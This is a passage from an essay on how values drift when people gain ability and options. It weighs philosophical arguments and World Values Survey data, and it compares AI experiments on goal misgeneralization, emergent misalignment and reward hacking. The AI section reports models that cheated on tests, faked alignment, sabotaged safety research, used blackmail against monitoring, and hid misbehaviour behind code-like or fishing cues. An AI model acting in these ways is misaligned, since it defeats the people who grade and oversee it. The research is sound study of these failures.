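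Motivated reasoning, in which people argue their way to what they already want, makes both checks fail in the same direction. Dai suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where some people exploited such weaknesses in others. Nazism appealed to disgust and loyalty as well as to theory, so many of its followers probably felt no conflict, though Slepnev could still cite it as an example of theory running out of control.

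Reasoning and gut feelings can check each other, but a person can also be so confident in one that she dismisses the other. Enhancement might make this more common. If her reasoning improves enormously and her gut feelings stay the same, she will have a clever argument against nearly every feeling of unease.

### Which version of the person decides

So far "correct" has meant something like "what the person would want after reflecting well". Carlsmith has examined a version of this idea at length, which he calls idealizing subjectivism. It holds that something is valuable for a person if an idealized version of that person would value it, for example one who has full information or has resolved every inconsistency. This was roughly his best guess about the nature of value, but he came to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard.

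He contrasts people with an imaginary robot that has "maximize paperclips" written in a particular slot. Engineers could make the robot more knowledgeable and then check the slot to see whether its goal had changed. People have no such slot. Their beliefs, habits and wants are tangled together, and idealization is supposed to turn them into definite values. On this view, a person's values are whatever the process produces, so an engineer can't simply require it to leave them unchanged.

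Full information would also require a mind far bigger than a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself, called galaxy Joe, with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. He says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, but he can't convey its appeal to anyone with a smaller mind. Carlsmith can create either this world or a meadow of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he had gone through the same process, but that doesn't tell him whether galaxy Joe sees something precious or has gone wrong.

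The problem also arises at ordinary scale. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would work on her too. She is inclined to call this brainwashing, though after reading the novel she would say it had opened her eyes. Whether her reflection includes reading it is a choice she has to make, and that choice may determine what she ends up valuing. So may the order in which she reads the novel and its best critics. She could therefore reflect carefully in either case and reach different equilibria.

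One possible test is to distrust any method of persuasion that would work whatever its message. An orator who can convince people of anything would fail. But so would growing up in a town, which tends to make people love that town whichever one it is. A novel would pass, because its effect depends on what it contains.

The altruist could rely on her present views about how to reflect, but then she needs a reason why those views should outrank her present views about kindness. If she relies instead on her ideal self's views about reflection, she must already know which ideal self counts. Carlsmith concludes that she is free to decide how much authority to give her hypothetical selves, but that they can't make that decision for her.

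One reader of his essay proposed using mild, conservative reflection to settle questions you are unsure about, while protecting the convictions you would hate to lose. The reader reasoned that the more certain you are of a conviction, the more you stand to lose by handing it over to a procedure you poorly understand. This policy would prevent a lot of drift, but it would also have protected a confident slave owner's belief that slavery was right.

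Dai wants something better than caution. He thinks people need some kind of breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning works, to know the right way to reflect on values.

### Sound reasoning that overturns values

Even if somebody found the right way to reflect, it might remove values that people now hold dear. Dale and Saad explain evolutionary debunking arguments with the case of a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discovers that he was given a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief may still be true, and one species of baobab does grow there. But he has lost his reason for holding it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

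Debunkers think natural selection shaped our values without tracking moral truth, rather like the pill. Some question particular values, such as the wish for retribution or the tendency to count animals for less because they aren't human, while others question all of morality. According to Dale and Saad, the philosopher Sharon Street argues that, as far as anyone can tell, knowing moral truths would not have helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if evolved values matched moral truths that exist independently of us.

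Street herself gives up the independent truths. She thinks moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's actual attitudes. Dale and Saad point out that particular values can still be mistaken on this view, even though there are no external truths for them to fail to match. They imagine a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If reflection with full information, including how the belief evolved, would eliminate it, then the belief is mistaken by a standard that comes from the person's own attitudes.

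A person can reason well and still lose some of her values. Whether that is bad depends on which ones she loses, and many people would be glad if the wish for retribution disappeared.

Debunking arguments are very controversial. Some philosophers object that these arguments would discredit far too many other beliefs. Dale and Saad think that when an argument threatens most of what a person believes, it may be more reasonable to reject it. But even an unsound argument can change someone's values.

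Dale and Saad discuss this danger for AI systems. A system that never encounters debunking arguments in training may predictably change its values when it encounters them later. Hiding the arguments probably won't work, because a capable system could reconstruct them and might infer from the secrecy that they were good. Hiding them from enhanced people seems just as futile. People could study the arguments before being enhanced, but their reactions then might not predict how they would react once they could reason far better.

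### The pace of new options

The cult member, the altruist and the man with the ruined marriage might all recover if they had enough time before the next temptation. A toy model helps show how pace matters, though its numbers are invented and nobody has measured anything like them.

Let E be the error in a person's values, meaning how far her choices have moved from what she would endorse on good reflection. In each period she corrects a share d of the error, and then new options add an amount n, so the next period's error is (1 − d)E + n. The error levels off at n/d, where the correction dE equals n. With d = 0.2 and n = 1, it levels off at 5. If she starts with no error, the error reaches about 3.4 after five periods and 4.5 after ten.

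| Share corrected each period, d | Error added each period, n | Where the error settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 1 at first, then 10 percent more each period | It never settles, and eventually grows about 10 percent a period |

If new options arrive twice as fast, a person's error doubles unless correction also becomes twice as effective. If they stop arriving, she removes almost half of her error in three periods.

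Enhancement would probably raise both d and n, and the optimistic case depends on d keeping up with n. It might not, because an inventor finds out quickly whether her machine works, but nobody has a comparable test for a moral conclusion. Dai worries that AI will speed up work whose results are easy to check more than it speeds up philosophy, and the same could happen with very clever people. Benson-Tilsen, by contrast, claims that people who understand more are better able to value well. No one has data that would settle this.

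The simple model also assumes, too optimistically, that a badly mistaken person corrects the same share of her error as a slightly mistaken one. Suppose instead that the share shrinks as the error E grows, so that d = 0.2 × (1 − E/20), and that new options add 0.75 to the error per period. The error still settles at 5 if it starts below 15, a range called the basin of attraction. Above 15, she corrects less than new options add, and the error grows without limit. If new options add 1.5 per period, the basin disappears and the error grows without limit wherever it starts. Her behavior need not look alarming before the pace gets that high, so a good record at a slow pace is weak evidence about a fast one.

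Correction also requires that somebody can notice the error. If everyone lived on pleasant drugs without side effects, as one participant imagined, they would be unlikely to check whether they had wanted this. A person's ability to check must also be intact. A commenter suggested trusting a changed person's judgment less if the change would have left her unable to survive as a hunter-gatherer. This test would catch someone too contented to avoid predators, but it would miss a healthy and resourceful tyrant. A written record of her earlier values might be a better safeguard.

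Dai has described conditions that would give correction its best chance. He imagines a human mind running on a computer, living with other people in a familiar and supportive virtual world, and meeting new experiences only when it is ready for them. In the toy model, this person controls n. One critic said he would often trust real people in a situation over sheltered people reasoning about it from afar. His example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who defended waterboarding as an acceptable interrogation technique, agreed to undergo it, and quickly changed his mind. Dai replied that the sheltered people could seek out such experiences too, once they had worked out how to do it safely.

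Hitchens could stop whenever he liked, and his brain was much the same afterwards. Many steps in an enhancement plan are not reversible like this. A person who regrets having a hundred million neurons transplanted, for example, probably can't have them removed. In the first version of the model, if a tenth of the error that new options add were permanent, the correctable part would settle at 4.5, while the permanent part would reach 4.5 after 45 periods and keep growing.

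## How learned goals behave outside training in AI systems

Wei Dai compared people to machine-learned systems without running experiments, but researchers have since tested such systems. They can train a system in one range of situations, then move it to another and observe what it pursues. They can also repeat the training with a single detail changed, which is impossible with a person's upbringing.

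### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. During training the coin always lay at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a system stays capable in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

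The agent itself did not change when the coin moved. In every training level, "get the coin" and "go right" had required the same moves and so earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The agent is therefore more like the minister whose loyalty served him well until he had jobs to hand out than the lawyer whose values drifted.

An agent that ignores the coin can still look fairly successful. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes a similar agent that got the coin in 59.13 percent of the changed levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, since a character crossing a level often bumps into the coin by accident. The first agent may have done 3.63 points better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

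Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent's two learned parts had picked up different wrong goals from the same training. One part chooses moves, and the other estimates how much reward lies ahead. The estimates were highest at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 trials, away from the spot where the estimates were highest.

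In another test, researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem about 89 percent of the time. This is hard to call a mistake, because training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. Families who first faced a decision about a ventilator were in a similar position but, unlike the agent, they knew they were at a loss.

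More varied training helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the changed levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But an agent trained to find cheese in a maze kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. The variety also has to be of the right kind. The original agent had seen a huge number of different levels, but the coin was in the same place in all of them.

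### Emergent misalignment

Newer experiments use language models, which first learn from a vast amount of human writing. Developers then fine-tune them, or train them further, on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

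Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also produced it by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on good advice or secure code had no such effect. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect in o3-mini, even though a score for each answer carries far less information than a full example of a bad answer. The researchers concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains something that training can strengthen.

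The researchers then searched 2.1 million internal features for the cause and found ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest one usually responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned versions behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it is trained on. Further training on bad answers strengthens its imitation of villains, because villains give bad answers, and the model takes on their other habits too.

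If that is the mechanism, it probably doesn't apply well to people. A plumber who cuts corners for a year may become less honest about other things, but we don't expect him to start praising Nazis.

The effect also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models generally worse affected. Models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90 percent of the performance. But Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Turner and colleagues in which models with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, reached 40 percent misalignment. The details of the training evidently matter a lot. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats why the effects of narrow training spread so widely as a question that is still open.

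This misalignment at first looked easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. Fine-tuning it on good health advice instead cut them to 0.5 percent, even though the insecure code had nothing to do with health.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that such repairs can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent harmless conversation. Under 0.4 percent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3 percent when the researchers asked the same questions and told the model to format its answers like code. In a separate test, they trained models first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations,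 and cues related to code still triggered the misbehaviour.

They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

This matters for any plan to enhance people who are visibly altruistic. A selection panel sees candidates in offices, on their best behaviour, and might never see the situation in which one of them learned to be cruel. The experiments don't measure how many people are like that, but they show that a long clean record is weak evidence if all of it comes from situations unlike the one that matters.

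### When models learn to cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by writing a program that quits before the tests can run. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The same models also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better aligned than they were. The most reliable remedy was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but it didn't develop the wider misbehaviour. People seem to make a similar distinction, since bluffing at poker doesn't usually make them dishonest elsewhere.

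In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, gave the model hints about how to cheat, and trained it until it cheated nearly every time. They then averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether the model would frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system. Five training runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Runs that included permission to cheat scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. But in another replication, Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from giving permission in the models they tested.

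Jose and Stastny also tried to shape the model's attitude to reward hacking before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55. The documents did affect later behaviour when they tied cheating to ethical stances that had no earlier connection with it, but they did not break an existing link between cheating and being bad.

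So the opinions a model expressed poorly predicted how it would respond to later training. The parents of an engineered twelve-year-old could be misled in the same way if they relied on what she says about honesty, though they would also have had twelve years to watch how she behaves.

Learning to cheat doesn't always make a model broadly malicious. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but it did become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that two models trained to cheat became more responsive to whatever they believed the grader wanted, even in settings unlike their training, though the increase was much larger in one model than in the other.

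In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 tasks that they knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the model was willing to do serious harm to satisfy a grader, but it appeared aligned when no grader was involved. Capable agents also took unauthorized actions against real outside systems in 2026. Anthropic reviewed four incidents involving its own models and found no sign that the models were pursuing anything beyond their assigned tasks.

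These models seem to pursue reward by any means available, rather than harm for its own sake. That is still dangerous, and it may be harder to detect.

### Good behaviour outside training

Pessimists tend to collect the failures. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, complains that people who worry about alignment count bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that the problem is hard, but don't count good behaviour there as evidence that it is easy. He thinks simple training methods have produced dispositions that carry over fairly well, though imperfectly, to somewhat unfamiliar inputs. (He was about to start a job at Anthropic when he wrote this.)

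The repair with health advice is a modest example, at least on the standard questions. Anthropic reports another, in which some models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified what they were already doing, much as people do in motivated reasoning. More alignment training weakened this tendency on a test kept out of the training. But Jose and Stastny cite work by Korbak and colleagues, who gave models alignment training at an earlier stage and found that the benefits often disappeared after further training and didn't extend to more realistic tests.

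Carlsmith also asks how well learned goals have to carry over outside training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to produce a tangle of alien drives, which a superintelligence would satisfy at humanity's expense. Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that value is fragile, but he wants to build an AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue, rather than one that pursues long-term goals of its own. A refusal applies to an action rather than to the whole future, so the motives behind it can be odd as long as the AI refuses in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Similarly, an image classifier can be useful even though altered photographs fool it. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in AIs smarter than people, partly because it is hard to predict how those motives will apply to a new case.

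Some of this reasoning also supports the case for enhanced people. If an enhanced person will not lie to her colleagues or seize power, her strange taste in art or unusual views about the distant future are much less of a threat. But she will have long-term aims, and nobody proposes to train her to follow instructions. She would have to keep refusing to lie or seize power even when she could think of clever reasons to make an exception.

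### How far the comparison carries to people

The rates in these experiments don't apply to humans, so the 22.3 percent is not an estimate of how likely an enhanced person is to turn cruel. The results do show that a system can become highly skilled without learning the goal that training rewarded, and that good performance won't reveal this as long as the rewarded goal and its stand-in lead to the same actions. People also learn from a limited range of situations, so they too may have values that have never been tested where the value and a stand-in would lead to different actions.

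Childhood separates some goals that usually go together. A girl who is sometimes thanked for telling the truth and sometimes gets in trouble for it learns that honesty and pleasing adults are different things. Her upbringing supplies some of the variety that randomly placed coins supplied in CoinRun. Kindness is harder to separate from self-interest, because nearly everyone who has learned to be kind also needed other people's help and goodwill. If enhancement or wealth made someone independent of everybody else, part of what looked like kindness might turn out to have been a way of staying on good terms. That is a guess, but the history of rulers and the newly rich can provide some evidence about it.

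People also keep learning while they act, from reward signals built into the brain. The standard CoinRun agent had finished learning before its test, so it could have kept running past coins indefinitely. A child who found nothing at the end of a level would be disappointed and go back. *CoinRun* describes another algorithm that kept learning in the changed levels without receiving rewards. It went back for the coin where the standard agent got stuck. Built-in rewards can also mislead people, as they do with ice cream, but they give a person with a body a steady source of correction that the trained agent lacked.

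Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that an AI's values don't get corrected the way its predictive concepts do. If its concept of a human leads to bad predictions, the AI can discover the error and change or drop the concept. But no experiment can show that it values humans in the wrong way, and people don't want it to stop valuing them because the concept is no longer useful for prediction. Armstrong thinks people cope by noticing that a situation doesn't fit their usual concepts, finding others that do, and weighing them. He thinks they do the noticing half-instinctively and that current AI systems are bad at it. This favours humans over AIs, but it is less clear that it favours enhanced humans over ordinary ones, because nobody knows whether genes that raise IQ scores would also improve this skill.

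Quintin Pope responds to the comparison with evolution by looking at how individual people form values instead. He notes that the human brain is the most general learning system in existence, and that about seven billion people provide examples of how it comes to value things, whereas evolution shaped the human brain only once. Pope was arguing about AI, and one critic replied that greater capability can open up options with no precedent in the evidence. Pope's argument is stronger for enhanced people, who would have human brains and childhoods. The critic's reply still applies to them, though, because almost all of those seven billion people grew up with ordinary abilities among rough equals.

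Developers often reward AI models on the basis of tests and judgments that the models can fool, which is how reward hacking starts. Parents of a child engineered to be far more intelligent could face the same problem. Most parents can see through a four-year-old, but if their daughter can outwit every adult she knows by the age of eight, they may praise and punish her for years without knowing what they are rewarding.

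## How values changed as societies gained wealth and power

Humanity has already become enormously more capable, though nobody has yet raised a child engineered to be far more intelligent. Stone Age foragers could make fire and kill large animals. Their descendants, with much the same brains, can fly between continents and destroy cities. History is therefore a rough test of what happens to human values when power and options multiply, though nobody designed it as a test and the early foragers left no direct account of their values.

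### What the surveys measure

Good data begin only in 1981 with the World Values Survey, whose researchers have interviewed about 450,000 people in 105 countries over seven waves. An eighth wave began in January 2024, according to the World Values Survey. Interviewers ask whether divorce, homosexuality or cheating on taxes is justifiable. They also ask which qualities children should learn at home. People may choose up to five from a list of ten that includes obedience, independence, religious faith and unselfishness (Kulisch, Domínguez Rojas and colleagues, 2026, *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents*).

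The answers are stated attitudes, and not all of them express values. One mother might value obedience for its own sake, while another wants her child to obey because they live beside a busy road.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who founded the World Values Survey, and his colleague Christian Welzel place each country on a map with two axes. The survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes one axis as running from traditional to secular values, according to how much religious doctrine matters. The other runs from survival values, which put safety and conformity first, to self-expression values, which favour personal freedom and tolerance.

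Two such dimensions account for most of the differences between national averages, but for much less of the variation between individuals. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) found that two dimensions captured 81 percent of the variation in national averages across 40 questions. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* (Ruck, Bentley and Lawson, 2020) analysed 476,583 people's answers to 64 questions and found that the top two dimensions captured only 37 percent of the variation that the questions had in common. A country's position on these dimensions is therefore a poor guide to what any one citizen wants.

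### Growing up secure

For most of history, people lived just above starvation. Inglehart argues in *Cultural Evolution* that people in that position rally behind a strong leader and unite against outsiders. After the Second World War, economic growth, welfare states and the absence of war between major powers let a generation in the rich countries grow up taking survival for granted. That generation gave personal freedom a higher priority than their parents had. Welzel similarly argues that wealth and security lead people to want more freedom, and that they then press for democracy.

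Kulisch and colleagues cite an analysis by Santos and colleagues in which 39 of 53 countries moved towards values of independence between 1960 and 2011. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, found that the rules of daily behaviour have relaxed too.

The link between wealth and values is fairly strong. Jackson and Medvedev compared pairs of countries and found that those with similar incomes had similar values, even after allowing for religion, geography, inequality and political rights. The association ranged from 0.41 to 0.59 over the seven waves, on a scale much like a correlation.

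In *After Postmaterialism*, Inglehart replied to a critic that he had only ever expected the shift in values where security was rising. He blames growing inequality for the recent success of authoritarian movements in rich countries. His explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers measure insecurity separately from the attitudes it is supposed to explain.

According to Inglehart, most of the change at first came from older people, who largely kept the values of their youth, dying and being replaced by younger people with different values. Once the new norms seemed dominant, the pressure to conform began to favor them, and change became much faster. By 2015 a majority of the US Supreme Court supported same-sex marriage, and Inglehart remarks that even elderly judges wanted to be on the right side of history.

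Neither process is much like one person gaining great ability in midlife. An adult with an enhanced brain is somewhat like the Europeans who were already forty when their countries became rich, most of whom kept the values they had grown up with. This is mildly reassuring, but the economic boom didn't change their brains or make them cleverer than their neighbours. An engineered child would be more like the postwar children, who grew up under new conditions from the start and had dismayed many of their parents by 1968.

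### Whether wealth came first

Ruck and colleagues tried to find out which changes came first. Their survey data began only in 1990, so they used people's decades of birth to reach back to 1900. If values form early and last, researchers can learn something about the values of the 1930s by surveying people who grew up then, even sixty years later.

Across 109 countries, rises in secular values preceded rises in income and secondary schooling, and rises in tolerance preceded democracy. Income did not predict later changes in values, and neither did life expectancy, which is probably a better measure of whether people can take survival for granted. These findings contradict the first step of Inglehart's account but agree with his view that values tend to change before political institutions do.

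The result depends heavily on the assumptions that values stay fixed after youth and that the survivors of each decade resemble those who died or emigrated. Even if values did change before incomes, a third factor could have caused both changes. The result still counts against the view that people become tolerant because they have become rich.

Schooling may also explain some of the change in values. Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna compared 268,992 people in 95 countries in *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* (2026). WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. More educated people held values closer to those of Western countries, but people with higher incomes or social status did not show the same pattern, according to LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026). Muthukrishna thinks this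 is because school systems everywhere still carry traces of their Western origins.

If he is right, some of the apparent effect of security and wider options comes from teachers. But the study compared people at one point in time, so it can't rule out that people who already leaned towards Western values stayed in school longer. His explanation would mean that an engineered child's values depend a good deal on who educates her, at least while she still thinks her teachers are worth listening to.

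### Richer and further apart

Jackson and Medvedev found that countries' values grew further apart, the opposite of what would be expected if greater capability led everyone towards the same values. Among the 76 countries that took part in the survey more than once, the spread of national averages grew on 27 of the 40 questions. Between the first and last waves, it grew by 141 percent for the acceptability of homosexuality, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for the importance of obedience in children.

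| Share naming obedience as an important quality in children | First survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 39 percent | 18 percent |
| Pakistan | 32 percent | 49 percent |

The pattern also appeared among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, so new countries joining the survey don't explain it. But most of the increase in spread came early, and among those 33 countries the spread did not grow significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. Neighbouring countries became more alike even as regions drew apart.

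Greater wealth was associated with more distinctive values in Europe but had no clear association with them in Asia or Africa. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. Over the same period, acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened by half. The share of people who thought children should learn responsibility rose from 19 to 52 percent in Hong Kong but fell slightly in Canada.

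Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, proposes that people use new wealth to pursue what they already valued. He tests this in China, where rice farmers had to share irrigation and labour and wheat farmers mostly didn't. Both kinds of region became more than a hundred times richer between 1982 and 2020. The correlation between a province's history of rice farming and signs of collectivism, such as three generations living together, rose from 0.18 to 0.38. China has only about thirty provinces, so a rise of that size could easily be noise.

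Talhelm also cites a study of 80,000 people in 76 countries, which found that men and women differed more in preferences such as patience and altruism in richer countries. The correlation between the size of these differences and national income was 0.67. Talhelm doesn't expect this pattern everywhere. Money directly makes it easier to divorce or live alone, so he expects such behaviour to become more similar as countries grow rich, and attitudes to become less similar.

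Talhelm's model makes Carlsmith's example of two enhanced sisters more plausible. Small differences between the sisters that hardly mattered while they worked in the same office might grow once each could do nearly anything she liked.

Although countries' values have grown apart, the richest people so far still have recognisable and fairly orderly values. Wei Dai feared that people with vastly more options would end up making more or less random judgments. If that had started to happen, people in the same country should increasingly disagree, but Jackson and Medvedev found that disagreement rose in some countries and fell in others, with no general trend. The World Values Survey also reports that countries have kept remarkably stable positions relative to one another. However, the interviewers mostly ask about old subjects like God, marriage and children, not the sort of choice Dai had in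 mind, such as whether to switch off a computer full of creatures that seem sentient.

### The widening circle and the larger crimes

Many people see moral progress in this history. They describe it as a widening of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take into account. The abolition of slavery is the usual example. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and ended slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s. The United States followed in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. Concern for animals spread during the same century, and in 1822 the British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle and horses.

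But greater capability had first made slavery much worse. Ocean-going ships let Europeans carry some twelve million Africans towards the Americas. The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, made cotton far more profitable, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 900,000 in 1800 to almost four million in 1860.

The record on animals is probably worse. Farmers now kill roughly eighty billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, and many spend their lives in crowded sheds. Someone who would report a neighbour for treating a dog this way may still buy the meat every week. He feels pity when he can see the animal, but industrial farming put the animals out of sight and made the meat cheap.

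During the Second World War, values, or at least conduct, changed within a few years. In September 1939 Franklin Roosevelt appealed to the warring governments not to bomb civilians, and Britain agreed. In 1943 British bombers burned much of Hamburg. In March 1945, while Roosevelt was still president, American bombers killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night. One generation replacing another cannot explain such a quick change. The habits of a desperate war probably mattered more than the new bombers, but the bombers made it possible to act on those habits at such a scale.

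Governments later agreed to treaties that restrict attacks on civilians, and Inglehart reports that people in rich countries have become less willing to fight for their country. These partial corrections fit the optimists' view that people eventually notice their mistakes. But a lot of damage can come first, and a group of very capable people might do more damage before anyone stopped them.

### Who is judging

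The World Values Survey describes humanity as "in the middle of an emancipatory moral progression". Most educated Westerners would agree, but they already hold the values it leads to. A devout farmer of 1850 would have seen his great-grandchildren's views on divorce and religion as a catastrophe. By his standards, much of this change was value drift, though it happened across generations rather than within one person.

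History would look like progress even if values had changed at random. Suppose each generation's values move one unit from its parents' in a random direction. After n generations, the typical distance from the starting point is √n units, so people today would typically be 2 units from their ancestors four generations back and 3 units from those nine generations back. Looking back, they would see values gradually approaching their own, and they would see the same pattern wherever values had ended up.

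The real changes were not purely random. Of the 53 countries, 39 moved towards independence. If each had been equally likely to move either way, the expected number would be 26 or 27, and 39 would be very unlikely. The result is less striking because countries copy one another. Sugary drinks have also become popular nearly everywhere, so a common direction isn't necessarily a good one.

Abolition is easier to justify than most changes in values, because its supporters could appeal to standards that many slave owners claimed to share. When Frederick Douglass spoke about the Fourth of July in 1852, he held Americans to their own Declaration of Independence. Enslaved people knew that slavery was wrong long before it was abolished. A similar argument is harder to find for the decline of religion, which a believer in 1850 would have rejected by nearly every standard he had.

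Relying on people's own reports of how well their lives are going avoids some of the difficulty. Inglehart reports that happiness rose in 52 of 62 countries between 1981 and 2011, and credits greater freedom of choice. Kulisch and colleagues studied anxiety disorders in children and adolescents across 70 countries. They found no worldwide link between these disorders and a growing emphasis on independence, but the two tended to rise together in Western countries. Both findings are correlations, and a contented population may still have lost something its ancestors were right to value.

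### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson doubts that modern values are moving in a good direction. In *Our Big Oops* he compares culture to a car that stays on the road only while the driver corrects its course quickly enough. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures, and conditions changed slowly. War, famine and disease often destroyed a culture whose habits served it badly, and its neighbours took over the land. He argues that these cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single worldwide elite culture. Few cultures now die, and activists change norms quickly for reasons unrelated to survival.

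Hanson expects norms to drift until they no longer help the people who hold them survive and multiply, because little selection is left to correct mistakes. Low fertility is his main example. He thinks some of the drift is random and some is a return to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and promiscuity and less war, work and religion. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as writing that he can no longer stay loyal to his culture's key norms, so in his case an argument about where values come from was enough to weaken his commitment to those norms.

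The surveys only partly support this picture. National values have diverged since 1981, which is hard to reconcile with a single world culture. Hanson could answer that he means elites, and White and Muthukrishna found that educated people everywhere lean towards Western values. But White also stresses that highly educated people around the world still differ a great deal.

A deeper problem with using survival as the standard is that selection favours cultures that last and spread, whether or not people would endorse them on reflection. The peasant cultures that came through centuries of war and famine were well adapted, and many of them practised serfdom, slavery or the subjection of women. Hanson anticipates something like this objection and replies that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants their descendants to achieve something has to care whether there will be any.

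The remaining selection still matters. Hanson notes that groups such as the Amish have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, a group would grow about 33,000-fold in three centuries. Inglehart, who views modern values far more positively, also observes that the most secular countries have fertility well below replacement, and that the world now has more people with traditional religious views than ever before. These trends could eventually reverse the shift he describes, but only if children keep their parents' values when they grow up in safety and go to school.

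## How people judge unfamiliar options in experience machine surveys

Most people have had years to form a view on the subjects that the World Values Survey covers. To study how people judge an option nobody has ever had, researchers have used a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In a passage titled *The Experience Machine*, Nozick imagined a machine that stimulates the brain to produce any experience a person wants. A woman floating in its tank would think and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. In his 1989 version, she enters the machine for life and forgets that she did. Friendly aliens provide machines for everyone, so she doesn't need to stay outside to help others.

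Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and concluded that they care about more than how life feels from the inside. For decades philosophers treated this as a decisive objection to hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a person's life go better or worse.

The experience machine also tests how values generalize. In ordinary life, having a friend and enjoying the feeling of having one nearly always go together, as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun. The machine offers the feeling without the friend, so people have to decide which they wanted.

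### Refusing to enter and refusing to leave

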